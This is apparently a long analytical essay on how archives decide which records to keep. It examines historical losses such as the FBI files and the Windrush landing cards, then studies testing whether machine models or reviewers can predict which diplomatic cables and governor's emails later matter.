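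Of the 15,901 FBI files in the main results, appraisers rated the research potential of 149 as high, 777 as medium and 3,291 as low. They found no research potential in the other 73 percent. The archivists who had approved the destruction were therefore partly right, since most of what the FBI kept was routine. But they had approved it for nearly all closed field office files at once, so the valuable minority was lost too.

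Nearly one file in five concerned a possible violation of somebody's rights. The definition was broad and included any arrest, but the result still shows that a file of no interest to historians could be important evidence for the person named in it.

File thickness was the best single predictor of research potential. Two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick. Raters gave a high or medium rating to about half of the files long enough to need two or more sections. They could see how thick each file was, which may have influenced their ratings.

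Sampling could also miss valuable files, a risk for any system that tests only part of a collection. The task force used a table by the statistician Edward Bryant to control the risk of destroying a class that contained valuable files. If none of the 35 files sampled from a class had historical value, the archivists could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten files in the whole class did. But if a class of 50,000 files contained 4,000 valuable ones, a random sample of 35 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty.

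To find important files that a sample might miss, the task force sent about 500 letters to scholars, history departments and historical organisations. It used their suggestions and its own to list some 4,000 exceptional cases for the bureau to keep, regardless of what happened to the rest of the class. The list protected files that historians already knew or cared about in 1981, but it was less able to protect files on subjects that nobody had yet thought to study.

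The final plan made about 50,000 cubic feet of records permanent, roughly 20 percent of the total and six or seven times the usual share for a federal agency. It kept most of the thick files. It also kept samples from routine classes, up to 500 files to show how the bureau worked or 1,500 to 5,000 where researchers might want to do statistics. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* records that the judge accepted the schedule on 9 September 1986, 41 years after the first approval. It describes the appraisal as the most elaborate and expensive in the archive's history. Bradsher (1988), in *The FBI Records Appraisal*, thought it perhaps the most important as well.

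### The Grigg committee and family history

In Britain, too, the office that created the records made the first decision about which ones to keep. Rock's *Brief history of record management at the National Archives* describes how Winston Churchill, appalled in 1952 by a plan to spend £300,000 on filing cabinets for government offices, suggested that officials pay more attention to destroying old papers. A Treasury official told him that they already had a committee in mind.

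The committee, under Sir James Grigg, proposed reviewing files twice. At the first review, about five years after a file went out of use, the department would ask only whether it might need the file again for its own work. Historical value would count at the second review, when the file was 25 years old. The committee assumed that a department would still find most historically important papers useful after five years, and so expected the first review to destroy few of them. The government accepted the plan in 1955, and it was still the framework for selection in 1991 (Hansard, 1991).

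The Committee on Departmental Records (1954) dealt separately with "particular instance" papers, meaning case files on individual people or businesses. It did not think that genealogical interest alone justified keeping them. This was understandable, because case files fill a lot of shelving, each concerns only one person or business, and few academic historians of the 1950s wanted to read them in bulk. But within a few decades, family historians had become one of the largest groups of archive users.

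Keeping only a sample worked poorly for the crew lists of British merchant ships, which record who sailed on each voyage. The Public Record Office kept a random 10 percent of the lists from 1861 onwards. A museum in London took most of the remaining lists from every tenth year, and a university in Newfoundland rescued much of the rest. A random tenth is enough to estimate how old sailors were or where they came from, but it is nearly useless for following one sailor through his career. If each list had an independent one-in-ten chance of selection, the chance of finding him on five particular voyages would be one in 100,000.

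That sample was at least random. If a department keeps the case files its staff remember as notable, the surviving files will over-represent famous people and unusual disputes.

The damage done by the Grigg system is hard to establish. In 1981 a committee under Sir Duncan Wilson reviewed the system and gave the impression that departments had destroyed a substantial amount of valuable material. The government objected that the committee had produced little specific evidence. In a House of Lords debate reported in Hansard (1982), one speaker called this objection unfair because the committee had not wanted to start a witch-hunt and the government had never asked for examples in confidence. Even if the committee had given specific examples, it could hardly have shown what the missing files contained.

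### The landing cards

People who came to Britain from the Caribbean between 1948 and the early 1970s are known as the Windrush generation, after one of the first ships. Many had a legal right to stay but no document to prove it. The Home Office, which handles immigration, held landing cards recording arrivals in the 1950s and 1960s, and staff sometimes used them to answer questions about when someone had arrived.

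In 2009 officials approved a plan to reduce paper records, and in 2010 the Home Office destroyed the landing cards of Windrush-generation migrants. It later cited data protection law as its reason. From 2012 the government made employers, landlords and public services check people's immigration status far more strictly. Some of the Windrush generation lost jobs, homes or medical care, and the government detained or deported others. The public learned about the cards in April 2018, when a former employee told a newspaper that staff had warned managers against destroying them.

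The Home Office replied that the cards gave a date of arrival but were not reliable evidence that someone had gone on living in Britain. This is true, and claimants had to prove both arrival and residence because the law protected people who had settled in the country by 1 January 1973. Still, a card could have proved arrival for someone trying to document events from fifty years earlier, and it could have supported weaker evidence about the years that followed.

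Other evidence of arrival also existed. The National Archives holds passenger lists for ships from outside Europe up to 1960, so the cards would have helped most with people who arrived later or by air. Nobody knows how many claims they would have changed. The Home Office's defence therefore weakens the charge that destroying the cards caused the scandal, but it does not show that they were worthless. Officials had asked whether the department needed the cards, although the people named on them might have needed them more.

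### A census and a television archive

The 1890 census of the United States counted almost 63 million people. In January 1921 a fire in the basement of the Commerce Department burned about a quarter of the original sheets, and water and smoke damaged many others. In 1932 the Census Bureau, which had long since published its statistics, put the remaining sheets on a list of papers it no longer needed. The Librarian of Congress reviewed the list and identified nothing on it worth keeping. Congress authorised the destruction in February 1933, a day after President Herbert Hoover laid the cornerstone of the National Archives building.

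Only about 6,000 names survive from the 1890 US census. The loss is obvious to anyone tracing an American family, because it leaves a twenty-year gap between the 1880 and 1900 censuses, a period of heavy immigration. Historians also later learned to link people across censuses by computer, which requires the individual names that the published tables left out.

In the 1960s and much of the 1970s, the BBC wiped videotapes to reuse them and threw away many film copies. Tape was expensive, agreements with performers limited repeats, and viewers had no video players at home. A programme that the BBC could neither repeat nor sell seemed to have no further use. More than 90 episodes of the science fiction series *Doctor Who* are still missing. These losses are famous partly because viewers had recorded the soundtracks at home, and because copies sold to foreign broadcasters occasionally turn up.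 In 2013 the BBC announced that nine missing episodes had been found in Nigeria.

### Why the decisions went wrong

In all these cases, the people who made or held the records judged them mainly by their own needs. Records could be lost this way even when everyone was honest. FBI agents did send headquarters what they considered important, and the Census Bureau had finished with its sheets. Judge Greene added that staff are unlikely to take care of documents that could embarrass their agency or support a claim against it. This is probably the easiest cause to remedy, since an outsider can test an office's description of its files by reading a random sample. NARA's reviewers still rely partly on agencies' descriptions, and a US court later overturned NARA's approval of a schedule for immigration detention records.

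Unforeseen uses are harder to guard against. Nobody at the BBC in 1967 could have planned for the sale of old programmes on home video. But archivists and officials also failed to allow for some uses that already existed. Genealogists were visiting archives when the Grigg committee met, and Home Office staff were already using the landing cards to answer enquiries. In those cases the information was available, but the people deciding gave it too little weight or did not ask for it. An AI system could collect more evidence about present uses than a committee can, but it could not use that evidence to identify uses that nobody has invented yet.

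Lack of space often determined when archivists appraised records, and it also affected which ones they destroyed. Destroying a million case files frees far more space than destroying a thin file of cabinet minutes, and most case files are about ordinary people. According to a leaflet on sampling from MARAC, an association of archivists in the eastern United States, archivists often destroyed large series because a few exceptional files did not seem to justify the cost of keeping them all, and because they doubted that the files would support statistical research. The result is a systematic bias against records of ordinary people, even if nobody intended one. An AI system trained on what archives kept would learn this bias, but its training data would not show that a lack of space had contributed to it.

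Sampling saves space but limits the questions researchers can answer from the records. The 1981 task force recognised this when it took small samples to show how the FBI worked and larger ones for statistics. Neither kind of sample helps someone looking for a particular file. An archive that expects claims from individuals has to keep the whole series, or at least an index with the essential facts about each person.

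### Losses that nobody notices

These cases can't show how often archivists make mistakes. People notice a loss when a copy or an index entry survives, or when a witness or a disappointed claimant reports it. *Doctor Who* fans have catalogued every missing episode, but few people would know if a regional news bulletin from the same period were missing, even though it may have had more historical value. The known cases therefore over-represent records that somebody was already looking for.

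A collection of notorious mistakes can also create the opposite bias, making appraisal look worse than it is, because nobody writes articles about worthless files that archives correctly destroyed. We cannot calculate a rate of false negatives without knowing how many valuable records disappeared unnoticed or how many disposals were right. Judge Greene faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He wrote that he could not fully document the harm because only the FBI had seen the files before it destroyed them.

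The 1981 task force identified 968 headquarters files with counterparts in the seven field offices it visited. The bureau had destroyed so many of the field office files that the archivists could find and read fewer than 200. In 60 percent of the pairs they compared, both files received the same rating for research potential. In the rest, the headquarters file received the higher rating slightly more often.

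This seems to support the bureau's claim that headquarters already had what mattered. The missing files leave some doubt, although most of the surviving older field files were ones the offices had chosen to keep, which should have made the field offices look better. The more serious problem is that two files can deserve the same rating but contain different information. In the wider sample, files from the field offices in charge of a case more often held surveillance logs, interview notes and wiretap transcripts. The National Archives and Records Service acknowledged that its data did not show whether headquarters had the same information in another form.

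Researchers cannot recover the contents of destroyed files through a later comparison. To calculate an error rate for appraisal decisions, they need a collection in which the records that people judged unimportant also survived.

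## Can later significance be predicted? The test on diplomatic cables

The US State Department's cables from the 1970s come close to being such a collection. The department began storing them electronically in 1973, and researchers can now read almost two million, most of them routine. Official historians later picked out the few they thought best documented American foreign policy. In *Predicting History*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) used both sets to ask whether a person or a machine could have told at the time which cables historians would want, as a test of Arthur Danto's argument that nobody can.

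### The ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down. He argued that this chronicler would still be unable to say which events were significant. The argument has four steps:

1. Historians describe events by referring to later ones. Nobody in 1618 could have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences.
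2. An event's historical significance lies largely in the narrative sentences that are true of it. Isaac Newton's birth interests historians because of what he did as an adult.
3. Nobody can know a narrative sentence before the later event happens. On Danto's view of time, nothing yet makes the sentence true or false.
4. The chronicler knows only what has happened so far, and so cannot know an event's significance.

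More information about the present would not help. To know in July 1789 what the storming of the Bastille would mean to historians, the chronicler would have had to foresee the French Revolution and how it would change people's ideas about sovereignty.

Yet people do recognise some historic events almost at once. Within days, contemporaries saw the storming of the Bastille as a legitimate act of popular revolution, and commentators immediately hailed the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall as historic. Danto could reply that these people guessed well but did not know. His argument would then stand, but it would be less relevant to archives, since an archivist deciding what to keep only needs a good guess. Famous examples can't show how often such guesses are right, because people forget the events that somebody called historic but that came to nothing. Risi and colleagues searched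 the web for "historic moment" and found more than 100 uses a month.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophical reply, accepts the argument but disputes its importance. It distinguishes two reasons why significance may become clear only later. Danto's is that the later events have not happened yet, and the other is that people may lack the necessary concept. For example, many old astronomical photographs contain images of black holes, which nobody could recognise before astronomers had the idea of a black hole. The paper concludes that this has little practical importance, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. That seems right for historians and astronomers, who can wait, but not for an archivist who has to approve a disposal list. The old photographs are useful now only because somebody kept them.

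*Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* (Virmajoki, 2025) objects that Danto confuses an event's properties with its relations to other events. On this view, the chronicler of 1618 missed nothing about the event itself. The objection may matter for the theory of historical knowledge, but it doesn't help an archivist, who has to guess how the event will relate to later ones.

### How important a cable seemed at the time

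Washington and its embassies exchanged important information mainly by cable. The study covered 1,952,029 cables sent between 1973 and 1979, on matters ranging from arms treaties to travel schedules and embassy parties. To find out which ones mattered later, the researchers used *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's official documentary history, whose editors work decades after the events. The editors had chosen 1,723 of the cables, or about one in 1,130.

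The researchers had to infer how important diplomats of the 1970s thought their cables were, because nobody had asked the diplomats to rate them. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 labels that seemed to indicate higher or lower importance, each with a weight in the cable's score. The label "Cherokee", for example, meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Labels for administrative business lowered the score. The score is a reasonable stand-in for contemporary opinion, but it reflects the historians' reading of the diplomats' labels, not the diplomats' own forecast of what later generations would want.

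The score worked well on an easy version of the task, reaching a best F1 of 0.86 when the researchers mixed the 1,723 chosen cables with an equal number of others. With the same score, F1 fell to 0.33 when there were 50 unchosen cables for every chosen one, and to 0.05 on the whole collection. Wrongly picking a few cables in every thousand matters little when half the cables are valuable, but when only one in 1,130 is, the wrong picks outnumber the right ones.

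Historians were only four percentage points more likely to choose the highest-scoring cables than the lowest-scoring ones, which Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) described as a weak correspondence. That description understates the result, because the average cable had less than a 0.1 percent chance of being chosen, so a chance of about 4 percent is more than forty times the average. The diplomats' labels did help predict the historians' choices, but far too weakly to identify individual cables reliably.

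### The model's results for 1979

The researchers then built what they called a simulated ideal chronicler. It used boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model received the labels and other data attached to each cable, along with a summary of the text. To produce the summary, software grouped words that tend to occur together into 500 topics and estimated how much of each cable belonged to each topic. The researchers trained the model on the historians' choices among the cables of 1973 to 1978, then tested it on 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

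| | Picked out | Of these, chosen by historians | Chosen but missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary score | 770 | 17 | 151 | 0.022 | 0.101 | 0.036 |
| Model | 200 | 27 | 141 | 0.135 | 0.161 | 0.147 |

The contemporary score produced 17 hits and 753 false alarms. Its precision is therefore 17/770, or 0.022, its recall is 17/168, or 0.101, and its F1 is 2 × 0.022 × 0.101 / 0.123, or 0.036. The model produced 27 hits and 173 false alarms, which gives a precision of 27/200, a recall of 27/168 and an F1 of 0.147. (The paper prints this as 0.14. The 0.05 that Scientific American sets beside it is the contemporary score's result for all seven years, not for 1979.)

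The model's F1 score was 0.147. It missed five out of six of the cables that historians chose, so no archive could rely on it to decide what survives. But the 200 cables it selected included 27 of the historians' choices, while a random 200 would include about 0.1 on average, so it did about 260 times better than chance. The result can be cited as evidence both that historical significance is extremely hard to predict and that it is far from random.

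Most of the model's advantage over the contemporary score came from fewer false alarms. The model also found ten more chosen cables, but that is weaker evidence that it is better. The two methods found only three of the same chosen cables. The model found 24 that the score missed, and the score found 14 that the model missed. If the two were equally good at finding chosen cables, a gap of ten or more would occur about one time in seven.

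The 25 cables that the contemporary score ranked highest but historians left out were almost all secret, and many carried "Cherokee" or "flash" labels. The top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he saw such errors as "a kind of narcissism of the present". The model gave more weight to subject matter and favoured cables about political negotiations and military strategy. Of the cables that historians included, the one it ranked highest was about ministerial talks on independence for Namibia.

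### Near misses and a cable about hiring

Some of the model's false alarms may not be errors, because an editor documenting a long negotiation may print only two or three of its many cables. Risi and colleagues read all 173 false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as the hits. Counting those 83 as hits raised the model's F1 to 0.24.

That figure follows if precision rises to 110/200, or 0.55, while recall stays at 27/168. But if 83 more cables are worth finding, the total rises from 168 to 251, which makes recall 110/251 and F1 0.49. Those last two values are too high, because the cables that the model did not pick surely include others on the same subjects, which would count as misses. Nobody read those cables, so the corrected recall is unknown. The firmer finding is that more than half of the model's 200 picks dealt with subjects that historians considered important.

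The misses are more worrying for an archive. Of the cables the historians chose, the one the model scored second lowest came from a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. Scholars now see the cable as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. According to ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), the department had dismissed 600 people on "morals charges" by the end of 1950. In 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissing a federal employee, and Time's *How Gay Is Gay?* reports that the Foreign Service officially ended its discrimination later that decade.

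The model had almost no way to detect the cable's significance. The cable was the only one of its kind among those chosen for 1973 to 1979, so the word "homosexuality" did not rank high in any of the 500 topics. The cable was also unclassified and carried an administrative label, both of which usually indicate routine business. The model failed because it correctly applied what it had learned from the historians' other choices. One cable cannot show how often this happens, but any system that learns from past choices will tend to give low scores to subjects that rarely appear among them, even with more data of the same kind.

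### The artificial archivist

Risi and colleagues nevertheless proposed using such a model as an "artificial archivist" that would pass a reduced set of cables to people, who would make the final choice. The model should therefore favour recall over F1, and they estimated that it might then find more than 80 percent of the cables that historians chose. Scientific American reports that the tuned model discarded 96 percent of the cables and kept 80 percent of those the historians chose.

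If those rates held for 1979, a historian would have about 12,900 cables to read instead of 321,654. About 134 of the 168 chosen cables would be among them, or roughly one in every 96, compared with one in 1,900 in the full set. The other 34 would be discarded, very likely including the cable about hiring.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how the ranking is used. It was proposed as a way to help historians find documents in a collection that an archive has already kept, where a missed cable is still available to anyone who searches in another way. If an archive used the same ranking to decide what to destroy, it would lose a fifth of the records worth keeping by its own standard. The 80 percent figure therefore supports delegating the order in which people read the cables, but not the decision about which to destroy.

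An earlier project on the same cables looked for events instead of single documents. *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (Gao, Goetz and colleagues, 2017) searched the records of 1973 to 1977 for bursts, periods when traffic on a subject rose and stayed high. The largest bursts matched events in standard reference works on the 1970s. *Machine Made History*, by History Lab, the Columbia University group behind this work, argues that such methods are useful because scholars do not always know what they are looking for. But a burst measures how busy diplomats were with a subject at the time. It can reveal a crisis that historians have forgotten, but it would not reveal a single cable about personnel policy that drew little traffic.

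### How fair was the test?

The official series reflects the choices of one group of historians, made for a particular purpose. The Office of the Historian's *About the Series* explains that the law requires a thorough, accurate and reliable record of major foreign policy decisions and significant diplomatic activity. A historian of migration or embassy life would choose other cables. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that inclusion was up to the subjective judgment of a few historians. Secrecy also affects what appears. The Federation of American Scientists recounts how historians denounced a 1989 volume on Iran for its omissions, which included the CIA's clearly significant part in the 1953 coup.

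The list of chosen cables for 1979 was probably also incomplete. When the journal accepted the paper in April 2019, at least nine volumes covering all or part of 1979 had not come out, including those on the Iranian Revolution, Poland, Western Europe, and Japan and Korea (Office of the Historian, *Status of the Series*, 2020). The volume on national security policy came out only in March 2024 (Office of the Historian, 2024). The study's figures are consistent with this, since historians had chosen about 0.095 percent of the cables from 1973 to 1978 but only 0.052 percent of those from 1979. At the earlier rate, 1979 would have had about 307 chosen cables instead of 168.

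Some of the false alarms may therefore have been cables that historians had already selected for a volume delayed by declassification review. This could have made both the model and the contemporary score look less accurate than they were. Eight of the ten cables that the contemporary score ranked highest in the whole collection concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution, so the diplomats of 1979 may have judged better than their 753 false alarms suggest. Anyone can now check the model's 200 picks against the published volumes, which could settle part of this question.

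Other features of the design made the task too easy. The researchers set each method's cut-off at the point that gave the best F1 on the 1979 cables, which requires knowing the answers. The training data gave the methods a larger advantage. The test year came right after the training years, so many of the same negotiations, conflicts and officials appeared in both. The training cables dated from 1973 to 1978, but historians chose among them decades later, when they knew how the Cold War had ended. An archivist in 1979 could have trained a model only on choices that historians had already made, about much older records.

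In one of the study's own examples, the model ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 percent, although it carried no mark of urgency and had gone to a wide list of readers. The cable ranked high mainly because of its topic, with terms such as "Iraq" and "Baghdad". The model had learned which topics matter from people who may well have had later wars with Iraq in mind when they made their choices, so the ranking may reflect hindsight rather than foresight.

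Some of these faults raise the F1 score and others lower it, so its exact value means little. They also weaken the paper's conclusion that Danto was "substantively correct". Danto's claim covers every possible observer, so the failure of one model cannot establish it. That model reduced each text to a mixture of 500 topics, and a better reader might have found more of the 168.

### Language models already know what happened next

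A current language model would read the cables far better than the model in the 2019 study did, but nobody appears to have repeated the study or tried a language model on the same cables. Simply asking a current model which cables are important would produce a misleading result. It would probably recognise the importance of the cable about hiring because its training data include decades of later writing about gay rights. The training data may also include the answers, since the State Department had put all 512 older volumes of the official series online in searchable form by 2018, according to HAC, the committee that advises the department on the series.

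Researchers call this problem lookahead bias and have studied it most closely in finance, where a model that seems to predict share prices may only be reproducing prices from its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how it arises. Training data often contain both the original news and later articles about its effects. For example, the model learns that a company announced a loan and that its shares then rose sharply. When someone later asks it to forecast from the announcement alone, it can repeat the outcome it learned.

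The size of the effect varies widely. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with a different cut-off date for each year, which lets researchers compare a model that could not have known the outcome with one that could. In one comparison, hindsight raised the average return by about a sixth, from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, used existing models and weakened the influence of remembered outcomes while the models generated their answers. In the most affected of five models, this reduced average returns by 67.1 percent for the period the training data covered. For 2025, which the data did not cover, the three larger models' returns changed little, as expected if the method removes memory without affecting skill.

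Memory and skill can be hard to tell apart from results alone. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) traces an older language model's long-range predictions of share returns partly to its memory of later outcomes and partly to lasting facts about each company, which even news more than three years old conveys. A model that ranks cables could likewise score well because its training data covered the Iranian Revolution, or because it has learned that arms negotiations usually matter. Only the second ability would help with this year's records. Memory may well account for more of the results with historical events than in finance, since people keep writing about a revolution for decades. That memory is also uneven. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models' recognition of news events depends more on how intense attention to the events was at its peak than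 on how long it lasted.

A model that knows what happened later cannot be fairly tested on prediction, but it may still be useful for reviewing old records. A British department that reviews its files from 2008 today has every reason to use what people have learned since then, and a language model can supply some of it. Reviewing records after a delay partly answers Danto, because some of the later events have now happened. Hindsight becomes a problem when an archive tests a system on old records and then trusts it with new ones, because a model could score very well on the cables of 1979 and be no better than the diplomats at judging the emails of 2026.

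### Models that stop at a date

Telling a current model to pretend it is 1979 does not solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested whether instructions could make leading models write like people of an earlier period, and found no evidence that the results were convincing. The paper concludes that only a model trained from the start on texts of the period is guaranteed to be free of anachronism.

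In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a language model from English texts dating from 1700 to 1913, totalling 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed traces of later handling, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits. The model's basic vocabulary also came from these texts.

The next stage, teaching the model to follow instructions, can also introduce modern influences, because developers usually use examples written by living people or current models. The team instead took its answers from the old documents and rejected any that contained a word not in the source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". A current model still wrote the first thousand questions, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

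To test whether the cut-off held, the team took descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured each model's surprise, meaning how improbable it rated the wording. Surprise rose for events after the cut-off in models built from historical texts, but stayed fairly flat across the centuries in an ordinary modern model. This is good evidence that the historical models lack knowledge of later events. Surprise does not measure significance, however, because a trivial event can be as surprising as a war.

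It is hard to keep later information out of a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained only on texts from before 1931, yet Luo and colleagues report that it can name the US president of 1936. It otherwise seems ignorant of later events. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes it doubting that a second world war will happen and picturing 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. These errors are consistent with Danto's argument, but a few anecdotes about one model do not prove it.

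These models are also worse at understanding text than current ones. On an easy set of science questions, the 1913 model scored 43.3 percent and the 1930 model 55.8 percent, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, scored 77.4 percent. A model with an early cut-off might therefore do badly at picking out significant records because it understands them poorly, not because the future is unpredictable. Researchers would need to compare it with a model of the same size and design trained on texts up to the present. The gap between their scores would show how much of the second model's success came from hindsight.

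A subtler form of hindsight may remain even if every text has the right date. Nearly 98 percent of the training text for the 1913 model came from books in Harvard's library that were later digitised. Librarians had chosen which books to buy and keep, so the model learned about the past from what people later preserved of it.

Developers are now applying the method to other periods. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cut-off in 1840. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a small model trained only on texts from 1976 to 1995. The 1976 starting date guards against the opposite error, in which a model reads old meanings into newer texts. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. But in a test on the cables of 1979, this model would still have 16 years of hindsight.

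A fair version of the cable test would need a model trained on nothing later than 1978. The researchers could give it the 1979 cables, with only the choices historians had made by then as examples, and compare its ranking with the completed official series. The test would still measure agreement with one office's editors. Risi and colleagues raised this difficulty, asking how far scholars agree about which records are historic and whether they might agree more with a model than with one another.

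## How consistently do human archivists judge? The repeat-review experiment

An AI system that disagrees with an archivist may still be as reliable as a second archivist, or as the same archivist on another day, so a fair test of the system depends on how stable human judgments are. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, measured this stability in one archivist, who had read 401,960 emails and later judged a sample of them again without seeing his earlier answers. They also used his answers to test their own method for finding records with less reading.

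### The governor's emails

Tim Kaine was governor of Virginia from 2006 to 2010, and his administration left about 1.5 million emails to the state's archive. The Library of Virginia (2018) hoped to put them online before Kaine ran for the US Senate in 2012, but staff had to read them one at a time, and the first 66,422 appeared only in January 2014. Roger Christman, the senior archivist for governors' records, reviewed all the emails in the experiment himself. Route Fifty's *Learning from a long-running digital archive effort* (2017) reports that he said 67 percent of the first 553,000 emails reviewed were not archival records.

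Christman first set aside the emails about the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, which had to be preserved as possible evidence under a legal hold. He then classified each of the other 381,819 emails as an archival record or a non-record. Finally, he checked the 146,594 archival records for anything too private or sensitive to release.

Only the question about archival records resembles selection, and answering it was easier than predicting historical significance. The Library of Virginia had its archivists apply retention schedules, which already set out which classes of record to keep, so Christman only had to decide which emails belonged to those classes. Judgments of significance are probably less stable than his were.

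### How technology-assisted review works

Lawyers use technology-assisted review to find the documents that a lawsuit requires them to hand over. In the version that Cormack and Grossman tested, it works as follows:

1. A person enters a query describing the documents wanted.
2. The system ranks the whole collection by how likely each document is to qualify.
3. The person reads the documents at the top and marks each one as qualifying or not.
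4. The system learns from those answers and ranks the remaining documents again. The person reads the new top of the list, and the cycle repeats.
5. The system tracks how many qualifying documents the person has found for the number read. This curve climbs steeply at first and flattens when few are left. The bend is called the "knee", and the system stops some way beyond it.
6. The system counts everything it ranked before the knee as qualifying and everything after it as not. If the person judged a document differently, someone takes a second look and decides.

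The stopping rule matters because people are bad at knowing when they have found enough. Cormack and Grossman cite a 1985 study in which searchers stopped when they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents, but had found only 20 percent.

The method combines two degrees of delegation. Up to the stopping point, the system only ranks documents and a person judges them. After that, nobody reads the remaining documents, so the system decides alone.

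Christman never used the system in the experiment. When the system presented an email for review, the researchers entered his decision from the original review. This allows a direct comparison with his unaided work, but it leaves out any effect a ranked list might have had on him. Other studies suggest that reviewers become stricter when a larger share of what they read is relevant.

### One archivist, three opinions

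At least two years after his original review, Christman re-read 2,798 of the emails. His answers differed from the original ones in 901 cases. About two months later, after reading more than ten thousand emails from another department, he judged those 901 again, still without seeing his earlier answers. The researchers treated this final opinion as correct. (The 901 cases don't give his rate of disagreement, because the researchers had drawn similar numbers of emails from groups of very different sizes. They weighted the results to estimate figures for the whole collection.)

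The experiment measured consistency by overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that both reviews picked divided by the number that at least one of them picked. Suppose an archivist keeps six emails out of 100 and, two years later, keeps six again, four of them the same. The two reviews picked eight different emails in total, so the overlap is 4/8, or 50 percent. The archivist gave the same answer for 96 of the 100 emails, but 92 of those were emails rejected both times. Overlap excludes these, so it is more useful than the share of matching answers when most records are worthless.

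For archival records, Christman's original review and his re-review had an overlap of 60.2 percent. He was more consistent about the legal hold, at 80.6 percent, and slightly more so about restricted records, at 64.2 percent. The F1 score equals twice the overlap divided by one plus the overlap, so a system that perfectly reproduced his original review of archival records would score only 0.75 against his re-review.

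His standard also seems to have changed. By the paper's estimates, in a full re-review he would have dropped about 31,000 of the 146,594 emails he had originally kept and added about 51,000 he had rejected. In his final review he became stricter again, rejecting about 70 percent of the disputed emails. Cormack and Grossman suggest he may have taken more care or learned more from seeing so many borderline cases.

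The system's picks overlapped with Christman's re-review by 62.1 percent, close to the 60.2 percent overlap between his own two reviews. Their overlap with his original review was higher, at 70.2 percent, but the system had learned from the answers in that review, so the re-review is the fairer comparison. For restricted records, the system did worse than he did, at 55.8 percent against 64.2.

### Why the savings were small

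| | Share that qualified in the original review | Recall, archivist alone | Recall with system | Precision, archivist alone | Precision with system | Emails read, archivist alone | Emails read with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 5% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 401,960 | 40,522 |
| Archival record | 38% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 381,819 | 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 18% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 146,594 | 38,048 |

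For archival records, using the system raised recall from 0.89 to 0.90 and precision from 0.84 to 0.89, but it reduced the number of emails to read by only 13 percent, from 381,819 to 332,410. Averaged over all three questions, that number fell by 56 percent, from 310,196 to 136,993, while recall fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and precision rose from 0.83 to 0.88. An archive that relied on the average would expect to save far more work on selection than Christman would have saved.

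The saving was small because so many emails were archival, and this method requires a person to read every document that is kept. Even a perfect ranking would have left Christman with 146,594 archival emails to read, so it could have saved at most 62 percent of the work. He also had to read past the knee and review some emails again. His inconsistency may have added to this reading, since emails he had marked as archival for no clear reason could have appeared far down the list.

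The method saves much more reading when few documents qualify. Cormack and Grossman ran it on a standard test collection of 567,528 documents, using other people's judgments on 49 topics. It required reading about 4 percent of the collection and gave better recall and precision than those reviewers would have achieved by reading everything. UK departments have typically kept only a few percent of their paper records, so if their digital files are similar, the legal hold may be a better guide to how much reading they could avoid than Kaine's archival emails.

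The Library of Virginia later used the method on 175,000 emails from Kaine's secretary of education. One archivist read 45,000 of them and found about 27,000 that were both archival and open to the public. According to the University of Waterloo's *Virginia first state to use technology-assisted review*, these emails, released in October 2018, were the first that anyone had prepared for public release using technology-assisted review. The archivist avoided about three-quarters of the reading, but these figures do not include the number of archival emails among the 130,000 left unread.

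The gain in precision is also hard to attribute to the system alone. The simulation took second judgments from Christman's re-review, whereas in his unaided review he judged each email only once, so some of the improvement may have come from asking him twice. The system chose which emails to ask him about again, which is still useful because re-reading all 381,819 would have doubled the work.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion?

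Cormack and Grossman assume that every document is either relevant or not, and that a reviewer's answer is imperfect evidence of which it is. If so, at least one of Christman's two answers about a disputed email must be wrong.

The assumption is easier to defend in legal work. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, showed eleven people, mostly lawyers and judges, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide. The volunteers gave many different answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent. A ruler would have settled every case, so people can disagree even when there is a right answer.

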